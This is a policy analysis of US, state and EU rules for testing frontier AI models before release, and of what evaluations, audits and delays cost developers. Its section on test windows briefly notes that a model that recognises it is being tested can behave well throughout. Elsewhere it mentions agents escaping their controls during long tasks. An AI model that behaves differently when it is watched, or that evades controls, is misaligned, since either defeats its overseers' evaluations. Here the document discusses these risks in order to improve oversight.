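U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It has no compute threshold, so it could cover the efficient models that the state laws miss. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests used to decide which models are covered.

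The NSA would also run a secure test-bed where companies that operate critical infrastructure could see how a new model affects their systems before its public release. An electricity company might find that the model can break into its network, and would then have two or three weeks to repair the flaw. None of the other proposals described here gives potential victims such a warning.

After testing, the NSA would offer guidance that the developer could follow or ignore. The law firm King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing system. It notes that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for disputes over the results. A developer that gave access on time could release its model on day 22 even if the NSA had just found a serious risk. A developer that withheld access would have seven days to withdraw the model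 and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports. The bill would have given the government 45 days of access. Opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026, the same day as the White House accord.

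An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and weights on request, and those that did not take part could not release their models. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so developers would not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

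### Who could stop a release

Testing matters most if someone can act on a bad result. In Illinois, and under the accord and the executive order, the developer decides whether to act. The Energy Department could in effect stop a company that refused to cooperate. In the EU, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, though outside evaluators have no veto.

The FRONTIER Act would give the US commerce secretary the clearest power to intervene. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect before the secretary completed a full technical assessment and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an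 order could go to prison for up to ten years.

How often the secretary could use this power depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. The secretary could therefore argue that the planned release of a dangerous model next week is enough, even if nobody is preparing an attack yet. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Fathom seems to expect a narrow reading, because it wants the government to have further tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

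The secretary could also do damage by misusing this power, for instance by suspending a company that had annoyed the president. The bill requires a written finding for a final order and lets the developer ask for a hearing, then go to court. But except for constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A 45-day delay could be very expensive for a company about to launch a product.

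Senate negotiators considered a draft bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

| Measure | Outside check | Before release? | Status in early December 2026 |
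|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly audit of compliance | Not necessarily | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| EU Code | Independent evaluators test the model | Yes, with exceptions | Applies to signatories |
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator checks controls | Not specified | Signed, voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government cybersecurity testing | Yes, if the developer agrees | In force |
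| FRONTIER Act bill | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest developers | Not necessarily | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| S.5061 | NSA access for 21 days | Yes | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Government access for 45 days | Yes | Blocked on 29 September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department testing programme | Yes | Not passed |

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

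Outside auditing may be one of the easier subjects for the next Congress to agree on. In September, Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saw support for it from both large developers and safety advocates. Senator John Hickenlooper has made third-party evaluation a priority, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that as of 4 December there was no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

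### When the developer pays

In all the private schemes, the developer chooses the auditor and usually pays it. An auditor that wants the same job next year has a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms face this problem too, but a large one has thousands of clients, while the FRONTIER Act's top tier may include only half a dozen developers. An IVO that earned equal income from six developers would lose about 17% of it if one left.

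The July text has oddly weaker conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs than for ordinary auditors. It bans payments that depend on the result only in the section on yearly audits. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must at least require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. The regulations should copy the ban, because an IVO makes a more subjective judgement and is therefore easier to influence.

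It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign the verifier, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Developers would also be less able to choose a specialist who knew their systems, and they could reasonably ask for the right to object to a verifier with ties to a competitor.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars, so some protection is reasonable. But an IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence and reputation without having to pay damages.

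### Finding enough evaluators

The people best qualified to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them, or recently did. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them, while a loose one would let people assess a former employer. A waiting period of a year or two would be a sensible compromise, though it would at first worsen the shortage of qualified testers.

The FRONTIER Act is evidently designed to give the market time to develop. The duty to hire an IVO would start no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the first licence followed in April 2028, the duty would begin in April 2029, and the first report might not arrive until October. The government's own auditors would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs and whether they could meet demand.

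Government testers would need more people as well. Suppose developers released 30 covered models a year, evenly spaced, and each team could test one at a time. At 21 days per model, the work would take 630 team-days a year and need two teams. At 45 days per model, it would need four. Releases tend to bunch because companies respond to each other's launches, so the real number would be higher. Governments can also struggle to match AI laboratories' pay.

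The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, but its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful. An evaluator who was well qualified in 2026 may need new methods by 2028.

### Weights and secret tests

Auditors have little need for a model's weights because they get their evidence from documents and interviews. Testers can also do a lot without the weights if the developer runs the model for them, turns off its safeguards and lets them train it further. They need the weights to study the model's internal workings in full, or to test it on a computer the developer doesn't control.

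The questions in a realistic national security test of a model's weapons knowledge may reveal classified information, so officials will not want to type them into a company's servers. S.5061 avoids this by sending the model's weights to the NSA. The company then has to trust the government with its most valuable asset, and thieves have a second place to try to steal it.

The NSA also conducts cyber operations, and S.5061's access clause does not limit what else the agency may do with a model that is good at finding security flaws. Requiring the agency to keep the weights within the test-bed and delete them afterwards would make the bill easier for developers to accept.

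For most other tests, the Code's approach is enough. The developer keeps the weights and promises not to look at the evaluators' questions. A determined developer could still look, so evaluators should hold back some questions for later models.

### What testers can learn in three weeks

The EU's Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Warner's minimum of 21 calendar days falls short of this because it contains only 15 working days. The executive order's 30 days would just about meet it if a developer offered all of them, and 45 days would comfortably exceed it.

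Whether three weeks is enough depends on the risk. Cyber tests fit easily within that time if the tester has already built them. AISI's 12 runs of its Zero Energy simulation with GPT-6.2 Astra would take about eight days one after another, and less in parallel. But AISI took five months to build the simulation, so a government team that started work only when it received the model would have nothing comparable ready.

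Laboratory trials take too long to fit in any of the proposed testing windows. The trial of novices by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of laboratory work, not counting recruitment and analysis. A government tester would have to rely on written tests and older laboratory results, as developers already do.

A longer test period would help testers only a little in assessing the risk of loss of control, because a model that recognises a test can behave well for 45 days as easily as for 21. They would learn more about this risk from the developer's records of how the model behaved during months of internal use. An IVO with continuing access could read those records, but S.5061 would give the NSA only the model and its software.

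If the NSA tests a model for three weeks and finds nothing, an attacker who spends longer may still succeed. Officials should therefore keep testing after release when a short test finds no problems, and developers should not advertise that result as government approval.

Developers could also change the model after handing it over. S.5061 does not specify whether further training restarts the 21-day period. If it does not, the public might receive a different version from the one the NSA tested.

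### Private verifiers or government testers

Private verifiers can recruit more freely than a government agency, and several competing firms are less likely to all miss the same problem. They can also work with a company for years and learn how it makes decisions. Government testers have threat intelligence that private firms lack, and they do not depend on the developer for income. A good system would therefore use both, with private firms examining companies continuously and the government testing the models that worried it most.

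Neither arrangement specifies how much risk is acceptable. Under the July text, private IVOs would largely make that judgement, within rules set by the Under Secretary. ARI and its allies argue that the government should make it because the public bears the risk. Their argument is strong for the overall limit, which is a political choice much like the limits on pollution or radiation. It is weaker for the choice of tests, where officials would probably fall behind and the IVOs' freedom to change methods is most useful.

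## What evaluation and compliance cost

These requirements impose four kinds of cost on developers: maintaining a standing programme of policies, legal work and records, testing each new model, hiring outside evaluators, and sometimes losing sales because a release comes later. For a leading developer, the first three probably total millions of dollars a year. The cost of a delay can range from nothing to far more than that.

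Leading developers already test their models, so the incremental cost of a legal requirement is smaller than the total cost of evaluation.

### The standing programme

Compliance work starts before a company has a model to release. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for developers, recommends forming a working group of lawyers, AI researchers and security staff. The group would compare the company's current practices with the statute, then draft a framework and keep a record of each version.

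Much of the work recurs. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework every year, keep records, and summarise internal risks for the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers or violations, and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation.

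Lawyers will also want to review system cards and public risk statements, because a misleading statement can break the law. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 (2025), three industry groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 has no such grace period, so a cautious company may pay for more checking than the law requires.

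The cost of staffing the programme depends little on how many models a company releases. If six people run it at $400,000 each a year, including overheads, it costs $2.4 million a year. That is $2.4 million per model for a company that releases one model a year, and $600,000 per model for a company that releases four.

### Testing each model

Most of the cost of testing is skilled labour. If 30 researchers and engineers who cost $600,000 a year each spend three months on a major release, the bill is $4.5 million.

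Running an evaluation can cost far less than building it. At the median price of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs of AISI's Zero Energy simulation cost about $2,000 in computing. If ten people, each paid $300,000 a year, spent five months building the simulation, construction would have cost $1.25 million, about 600 times as much as the runs. Evaluators can spread the construction cost by reusing a test on later models, but this one is already too easy, so they may reuse it on only a few.

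Computing gets expensive when evaluators look for rare failures. Excluding a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. These cost $300 if each is a short exchange at one cent, but about $5 million if each is a long agent task at $168. Developers can therefore test refusals of single requests thoroughly, but will probably run far fewer of the long tasks in which an agent might escape its controls.

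Trials with human participants are expensive. Paying all 153 participants in the 2025 laboratory trial of novices $25 an hour to attend every session, or 156 hours each, would have cost about $600,000, before the cost of laboratories, materials and supervisors. A study with the 290 people per group needed to detect a rise from 20% to 30% would cost about $2.3 million in participants' pay at the same hours and wage.

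*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends automated evaluations that regulators or developers could easily run on new systems. Automation would mostly reduce the cost of repeating tests, which is already low. The same paper notes that many existing evaluations measure capabilities without directly establishing how those capabilities relate to risk, so experts would still have to decide whether a high score means that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

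### Outside evaluators and auditors

An outside reviewer's fee depends on how much they examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive reviews, each with different costs and benefits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. Auditors cannot yet carry out the top two levels. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

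Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to conduct periodic deep reviews, run extra checks after a release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. A developer would then pay for auditing year-round, much as it pays for security, instead of buying one report per model.

Evaluators seldom publish their prices. In 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, assumed a rate of $3,000 a day per expert. At that rate, assigning two outside experts to each of the EU Code's four specified risks for 20 business days would cost $480,000. A compliance audit like the one Illinois will require might take four people six weeks, or 120 expert-days, and cost $360,000.

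Those rates may be too low now that several laws and agreements require work from the same few specialists. If the rates doubled, the two jobs together would cost $840,000 more. The developer's staff also have to answer questions, set up access and find documents. For a thorough audit, their time could cost as much as the auditor's fee.

### Total and incremental cost

The table adds up these costs for a hypothetical leading developer that releases one major model a year, follows the EU's Code and has a yearly audit under Illinois law. The last column shows the cost the rules add if the company would have done most of the testing anyway.

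| Item | Assumption | Total | Added by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing programme | Six staff at $400,000 a year | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Testing staff | 30 people for three months at $600,000 a year | $4.5 million | $450,000 |
| Computing | 2,000 long agent runs at $168 | $340,000 | None |
| Laboratory trial | 153 participants, plus laboratory and supervisors | $2 million | None |
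| Outside testers | 160 expert-days at $3,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Compliance audit | 120 expert-days at $3,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| All items | | About $10.1 million | About $2.3 million |

In this example, the rules account for about 22% of the cost. California's SB 53 alone might account for only the $1.2 million of extra programme work, because it requires neither outside testers nor any particular test. Under the full set of rules, almost all of the $10.1 million would be new spending for a company that had never tested its models.

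Some evidence suggests that the added cost is low for companies that already test. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, such as publishing system cards. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, all subjects of the company's earlier testing.

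Anthropic supported SB 53, so it had a reason to describe the law as easy to follow. Formalising a practice also takes work. A developer with two policies has to merge them or report under both to avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's two frameworks.

It is also hard to know what companies would have spent without a law. In the same letter, Anthropic warned that developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If that is right, today's voluntary spending is too high a baseline for measuring the law's cost. Suppose our developer would have cut its budget from $10.1 million to $4 million within two years without the rules. Keeping the full budget would then cost it an extra $6.1 million, even if it hired no one new. The public would also get more from the law, because it would preserve tests that the company would have dropped.

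### The Future Society's estimate for the EU

The most detailed public estimate of compliance costs predates the EU's final rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what developers of general-purpose models would pay to comply with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, the strictest version then under negotiation. The organisation used the result to argue for binding rules.

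| Item | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | About €483,000 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | About €981,000 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that five extra people would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Three were operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year, and two were researchers at €424,906, the highest relevant salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. It assumed the work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives 5.3 months at 10^26 FLOP.

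For external evaluation, The Future Society assumed ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, help from 1.5 of the developer's employees, and €30,000 in other fees. It assumed the work would take one month for the smaller models and three months for models trained with 10^26 FLOP. It also expected 10% of the smallest models and 90% of the largest to fail the first evaluation and need a second. At 10^26 FLOP, one round would cost about €216,000, and the expected average of 1.9 rounds would cost €410,201.

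The documentation figure comes mainly from the European Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk AI systems, a different category of product. The Future Society used the same figure for every model size.

The estimated compliance cost rises by about 70% between the smallest and largest models, while the investment rises 33-fold, so compliance falls steeply as a percentage of investment. The investment figure covers chips and other hardware, energy, and a year of labour, without subtracting the hardware's value after training. The Future Society defended this choice by saying that developers of the largest models often had to buy chips because cloud companies could not supply enough.

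The percentage depends heavily on whether the cost is divided by The Future Society's investment figure or by the cost of renting the computing. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the computing for a 10^26 FLOP model costs about $139 million. The Future Society's €1.41 million, or roughly $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used, is about 1.1% of that rental bill, compared with 0.07% of the investment figure. The $10.1 million budget in the previous table would be 7% of the rental bill and about 0.5% of the investment figure.

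Some of The Future Society's assumptions probably made its estimate too high, such as San Francisco salaries for every employee and the 90% failure rate. Others made it too low, because the internal team's cost covers only salaries, not computing or participants in human trials. The Future Society also left out existing red-teaming because it wanted to measure only what the law would add, so its figures are a poor guide to the total cost of testing a model.

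Since The Future Society made its estimate in December 2023, the EU has replaced Article 28b with the rules now in the AI Act, and the Code of Practice has set out a more demanding process than the one The Future Society priced. The hypothetical budget includes 160 expert-days of outside testing, nearly three times the average of 57 in the 2023 estimate for the largest models. Evaluators now also run long agent tasks and large laboratory trials. The Future Society's figures for models above 10^26 FLOP were projections, because no private company had yet trained a model that large.

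The estimate is still useful for judging orders of magnitude. For the largest models, extra staff work and fees would reach 1% of The Future Society's investment figure only if they cost 14 times what it expected. But 0.07% is not a reliable figure for the cost of complying with today's rules.

### Rinehart's estimate for New York

Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute and opposed New York's RAISE Act, gave leading language models the June 2025 text of the bill and had them estimate how many working hours a frontier developer would need to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

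A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first-year range equals the work of 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees. At $100.61 an hour, a rate for lawyers that California officials have used, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. Even at $600 an hour for outside lawyers, the highest estimate is less than $1.7 million. These figures exclude audit fees, computing and delay.

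The estimates are weak evidence because they came from language models rather than companies' records. A model can list plausible tasks and estimate the hours for each, but no frontier developer had complied with such a law at the time, so there was nothing to check the hours against. Several models may also make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. The true figure could therefore lie well outside the range.

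The version of the bill that Rinehart assessed included outside audits and a release ban. The law no longer includes either, so his estimate of compliance hours is probably too high for the remaining requirements. But New York now also requires ownership statements and charges large developers for part of the cost of running the law.

Rinehart (2025) had tried the same method a few months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, which compared three models' answers with official estimates for two California privacy rules and a proposed federal rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department.

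| Rule | Official estimate, first year | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours | 400–580 hours | 90–250 hours |
| California automated decision-making | 240–360 hours | 450–730 hours | 80–300 hours |
| Federal reporting on frontier models | 333 hours | Claude 1,140 hours, Grok 380 hours | 280 hours |

Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate compliance costs. The table only partly supports this, because ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure for the federal rule and partly below it for the other two. The evidence is stronger for later years, for which all three models gave higher estimates of the work than officials did. But both sets of figures are guesses, so a gap between them cannot show which is wrong.

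The federal rule is the most relevant of the three. The Commerce Department expected it to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. So some of the disagreement may be about the number of companies rather than the amount of work.

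Industry groups told the department that its total was much too low. The head of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though her firm does not develop frontier models. Rinehart also cites a federal review that found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

California's fiscal analyses cover only the state's costs, not those of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the state Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, including the cost of eight new positions. Later amendments assigned incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs could also reach the low millions of dollars a year, according to the California Legislature.

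As a rough illustration, if New York's new office cost $2 million a year and five developers split the whole bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. For some of them, this could be more than the extra paperwork costs.

### The cost of delay

The estimates so far leave out what may be the largest cost. A simple formula for it is:

cost of delay = w × π

Here, w is the number of weeks by which evaluation delays the release, and π is the weekly profit the developer gives up by not having the new model on sale. Testing can take much longer than w weeks, because a developer can test while it is still training the model, building the product or preparing to sell it.

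Companies' accounts give only a rough guide to π. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in sales and an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $77 million in profit a week. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $142 million a week, though the adjusted figure leaves out some expenses.

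A week's delay costs the company only the extra sales the new model would have brought, because older models stay on sale in the meantime. Neither weekly figure measures that loss. But each lost sale may reduce profit by more than the average profit margin. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company would have to pay for much of its computing capacity even if a new model sat unused.

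Consider a hypothetical developer with $1.3 billion in weekly revenue. Its new model would raise sales by 5%, or $65 million a week, and 40% of the extra revenue would remain after the cost of serving customers. The weekly profit forgone is then $26 million. If the finished model sits idle for three weeks while evaluators work, the delay costs:

3 × $26 million = $78 million

The delay would cost almost eight times the $10.1 million that the same kind of company might spend on its whole testing and compliance programme. It would still cost more than the programme if the model raised sales by only 0.7%.

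If the developer runs all the tests alongside other work that it has to finish before launch, w is zero and so is the cost of delay. If only the final check of the safeguards holds up the release, for one week, the cost is $26 million. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to start early, which also leaves more time to fix whatever the tests find. Bills that would give the government access for several weeks before release would likewise add no cost of delay if the developer would have spent those weeks on other preparations.

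Some testing cannot start early because evaluators need the version the company plans to release, and a bad result can add unplanned weeks. The Future Society assumes an average of 1.9 external evaluations lasting three months each, which would take 5.7 months, or about 25 weeks. If all of that time held up our developer's release, the lost profit would be about $640 million. The Future Society counted only €410,201 for the evaluations themselves.

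### Lost sales and postponed sales

Multiplying the weeks of delay by weekly profit can overstate the loss, because some customers will buy the model three weeks later. Whether the company recovers those sales depends partly on when the next model replaces this one. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model sells well for only 26 weeks and its successor arrives on schedule, a three-week delay removes about 12% of that period. If the successor is also three weeks late, the model keeps its full 26 weeks, but the company falls further behind its rivals.

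Anthropic warns in its filing that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, Yeni Şafak reports. A customer who needs a better model today may switch to another company and stay there, which makes π larger. If every major developer had to wait for the same tests, fewer customers would have a better model to switch to. A rule that applies to all of them could therefore cost each developer less than taking the same precaution alone, although competitors outside the law's reach would keep their advantage.

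A delay before release is also usually less disruptive than a withdrawal afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026). The order had nothing to do with evaluation rules, but any withdrawal of models already in use can force customers who have built products around them to find replacements at short notice.

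The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning about this kind of loss from Anthropic's own filing: if new abilities emerge after release, the company may need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Good testing makes this less likely, which offsets some of its cost. If withdrawing a flawed model would cost our hypothetical developer $1 billion, the $78 million delay would need to lower the chance of a withdrawal by 7.8 percentage points to pay for itself. That calculation includes only the company's losses. If the flaw could also help someone cause a catastrophe, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the three-week delay.

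## How the cost falls on large and small developers

The cost of evaluating a model depends mostly on the model and very little on the developer's size. A laboratory trial needs as many participants for a startup's model as for a large company's, and a lawyer takes as long to read the statute. The table compares two costs with a year's revenue at three companies. The first, $1.4 million, is close to The Future Society's estimate for the largest models, and the second is the hypothetical budget for a full year of testing and compliance.

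| Yearly revenue | $1.4 million bill | $10.1 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.8% | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.28% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.002% | 0.015% |

The revenue in the last row is about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share of revenue that the smallest company pays is 1,360 times the share that the largest pays.

Comparing the cost of testing with revenue exaggerates the hardship, though. A company with $50 million in sales can train a frontier model only if investors pay for it, and those investors can afford the $1.4 million for tests, which adds about 1% to the cost of renting computing power.

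A startup may find it harder to spare staff for compliance. Six compliance staff make up 7.5% of a company with 80 employees but 0.12% of one with 5,000. Delay can also hurt a startup more, because it may have no older model to sell in the meantime. If it spends $20 million a month on staff and chips, three idle weeks cost it about $14 million, ten times the $1.4 million bill.

### What the tiers change

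Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $500 million or less in yearly revenue only has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If this takes 200 hours a year at $300 an hour, it costs $60,000, or 0.12% of revenue for the company with $50 million in sales, instead of 2.8%.

With tiers, the smallest company in the large tier pays the largest share of its revenue. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue pays 0.28%, which is more than 100 times the giant's share but a tenth of the share the startup would pay without tiers.

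Revenue is a poor basis for tiers when a company has plenty of money but few customers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could enter the large tier with slightly more than $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. Compliance costs of $1.4 million a year would be about 8% of that revenue. But the same developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over those three years, so the costs would be at most 0.42% of its average yearly spending. The spending test makes the Act very unlikely to impose these duties on a company that could not pay for them.

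### The company nearing a threshold

A tiered rule concentrates compliance costs at the point where a developer enters the tier. Khan (2026) analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, she calls audits and pre-release evaluations a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier. She argues that the effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI's proposal settled neither.

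In principle, a company could hold down its sales to avoid the compliance costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $7 million in extra revenue to cover a cost of $1.4 million. It would be better off with exactly $500 million in revenue than with anything between $500 million and $507 million. That range is so narrow that a company growing by 50% a year would normally go from below it to above it in a single year. Splitting the business in two would not avoid the costs, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

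Staying below the compute threshold is much easier. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop training about 5% early and avoid the frontier duties in California, New York and Illinois, whatever its revenue. The model would probably be only slightly weaker. The developer would have to limit later updates, because its own fine-tuning counts towards the total. It also could not start a larger run and claim exemption until the total passed 10^26, because SB 53's definition, in the text at AGORA, includes a developer that "intends to use" that much computing power.

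Outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of avoidance because developers keep their compute figures secret. Avoidance probably doesn't explain why most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, since Anthropic has asked for a lower one.

A growing company also needs time to prepare. California's SB 53 bases a developer's status on its sales in the previous calendar year and gives no grace period. A company with $470 million in sales by the end of November might not know until late December whether it needed a published framework on 1 January. A cautious company would write one in advance and bear the cost even if its sales fell short.

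The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act handles newly large developers better than California does. A developer would have until 90 days after first qualifying as large, or a year after the bill became law, whichever was later, to publish its framework and hire an auditor. California could copy this grace period without giving up much safety.

California's Department of Technology must consider some of these problems when it reviews the definitions each year, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The two aims can conflict. A developer knows its planned compute before training but can hide the figure. Revenue is public if the company is listed, though the total isn't final until the year ends.

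### Capable models from small companies

SB 53's findings call for "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that exempting these companies carries a risk, since in the future their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed at that time".

That time may be close. In the discussion started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov estimates that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, recent improvements in training methods could reduce the compute needed to about 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded startup could raise the money for that much compute. Nesov is guessing at figures that Anthropic has not published, and a startup without Anthropic's methods would need more compute. But such methods tend to spread as researchers publish and change jobs.

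If this startup's revenue stayed below $500 million, California would let it release the model without saying whether it had tested the model's ability to help with weapons. This exemption is a bad trade for the public because, on the figures above, it would save the startup only about $1.3 million a year, or 1% of the computing cost of one training run.

Legislators could close most of the gap by requiring every frontier developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment, while still exempting small developers from the framework and the reports on internal use. The FRONTIER Act seems to do this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, transparency reports from all frontier developers would cover risk assessments. A developer that had done no assessment could still publish a very short summary, so the rule would also need to set a minimum amount of testing.

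### The open-weight developer

A company that publishes a model's weights has fewer continuing duties than one that runs the model for customers. SB 53 requires a transparency report at release, but the developer does not have to write another each time someone else modifies the model. It has to report only the critical safety incidents it discovers, and a developer that cannot see how people use private copies will discover few of them.

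The work shifts to before release, because the developer has to consider how other people could modify the model. Suppose its staff retrain the model in ten ways, for instance to stop it refusing requests or to restore knowledge they left out of its training data. If they then run 200 long agent tasks on each version at $168 a run, the runs would cost $336,000 in computing, which roughly doubles the computing item in the hypothetical budget.

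A bad evaluation result costs a developer more than the tests themselves. A company that hosts its own model can respond by adding a filter or limiting access to vetted customers. An open-weight developer may have to cancel the release, and a small company that relies on free downloads to win users may have no other way to compete.

During the debate over SB 1047, open-source developers worried more about being held responsible for other people's changes to their models than about testing costs. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who argued that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Supporters of the bill answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could publish any model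 once safety tests had reasonably ruled out highly hazardous capabilities.

That answer was only partly reassuring, because no set of tests can cover every later modification, and a court might have had to decide years afterwards whether the developer's tests had been reasonable. SB 53 largely removes this worry because it does not penalise a developer for harm that someone else causes with a modified copy. But nobody may have to evaluate the modified version, since the original developer did not make it and the company that did may have used too little compute for the law to cover it.

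### Companies that adapt a model or buy access

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model usually has no evaluation duties under these laws, but it may still pay a lawyer to confirm this. Twenty hours at $600 an hour comes to $12,000, or 0.24% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in sales. A newly large developer pays almost the same share for actual compliance. Most fine-tuning firms could skip the advice, since a typical fine-tuning run uses about a thousandth of the compute at which the American duties begin.

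The adapting firm's larger risk is its dependence on the original developer. If it fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers, it could lose its product overnight when the developer takes the model offline because of an evaluation or a government order. A firm that has downloaded the weights can keep working after the developer withdraws the model.

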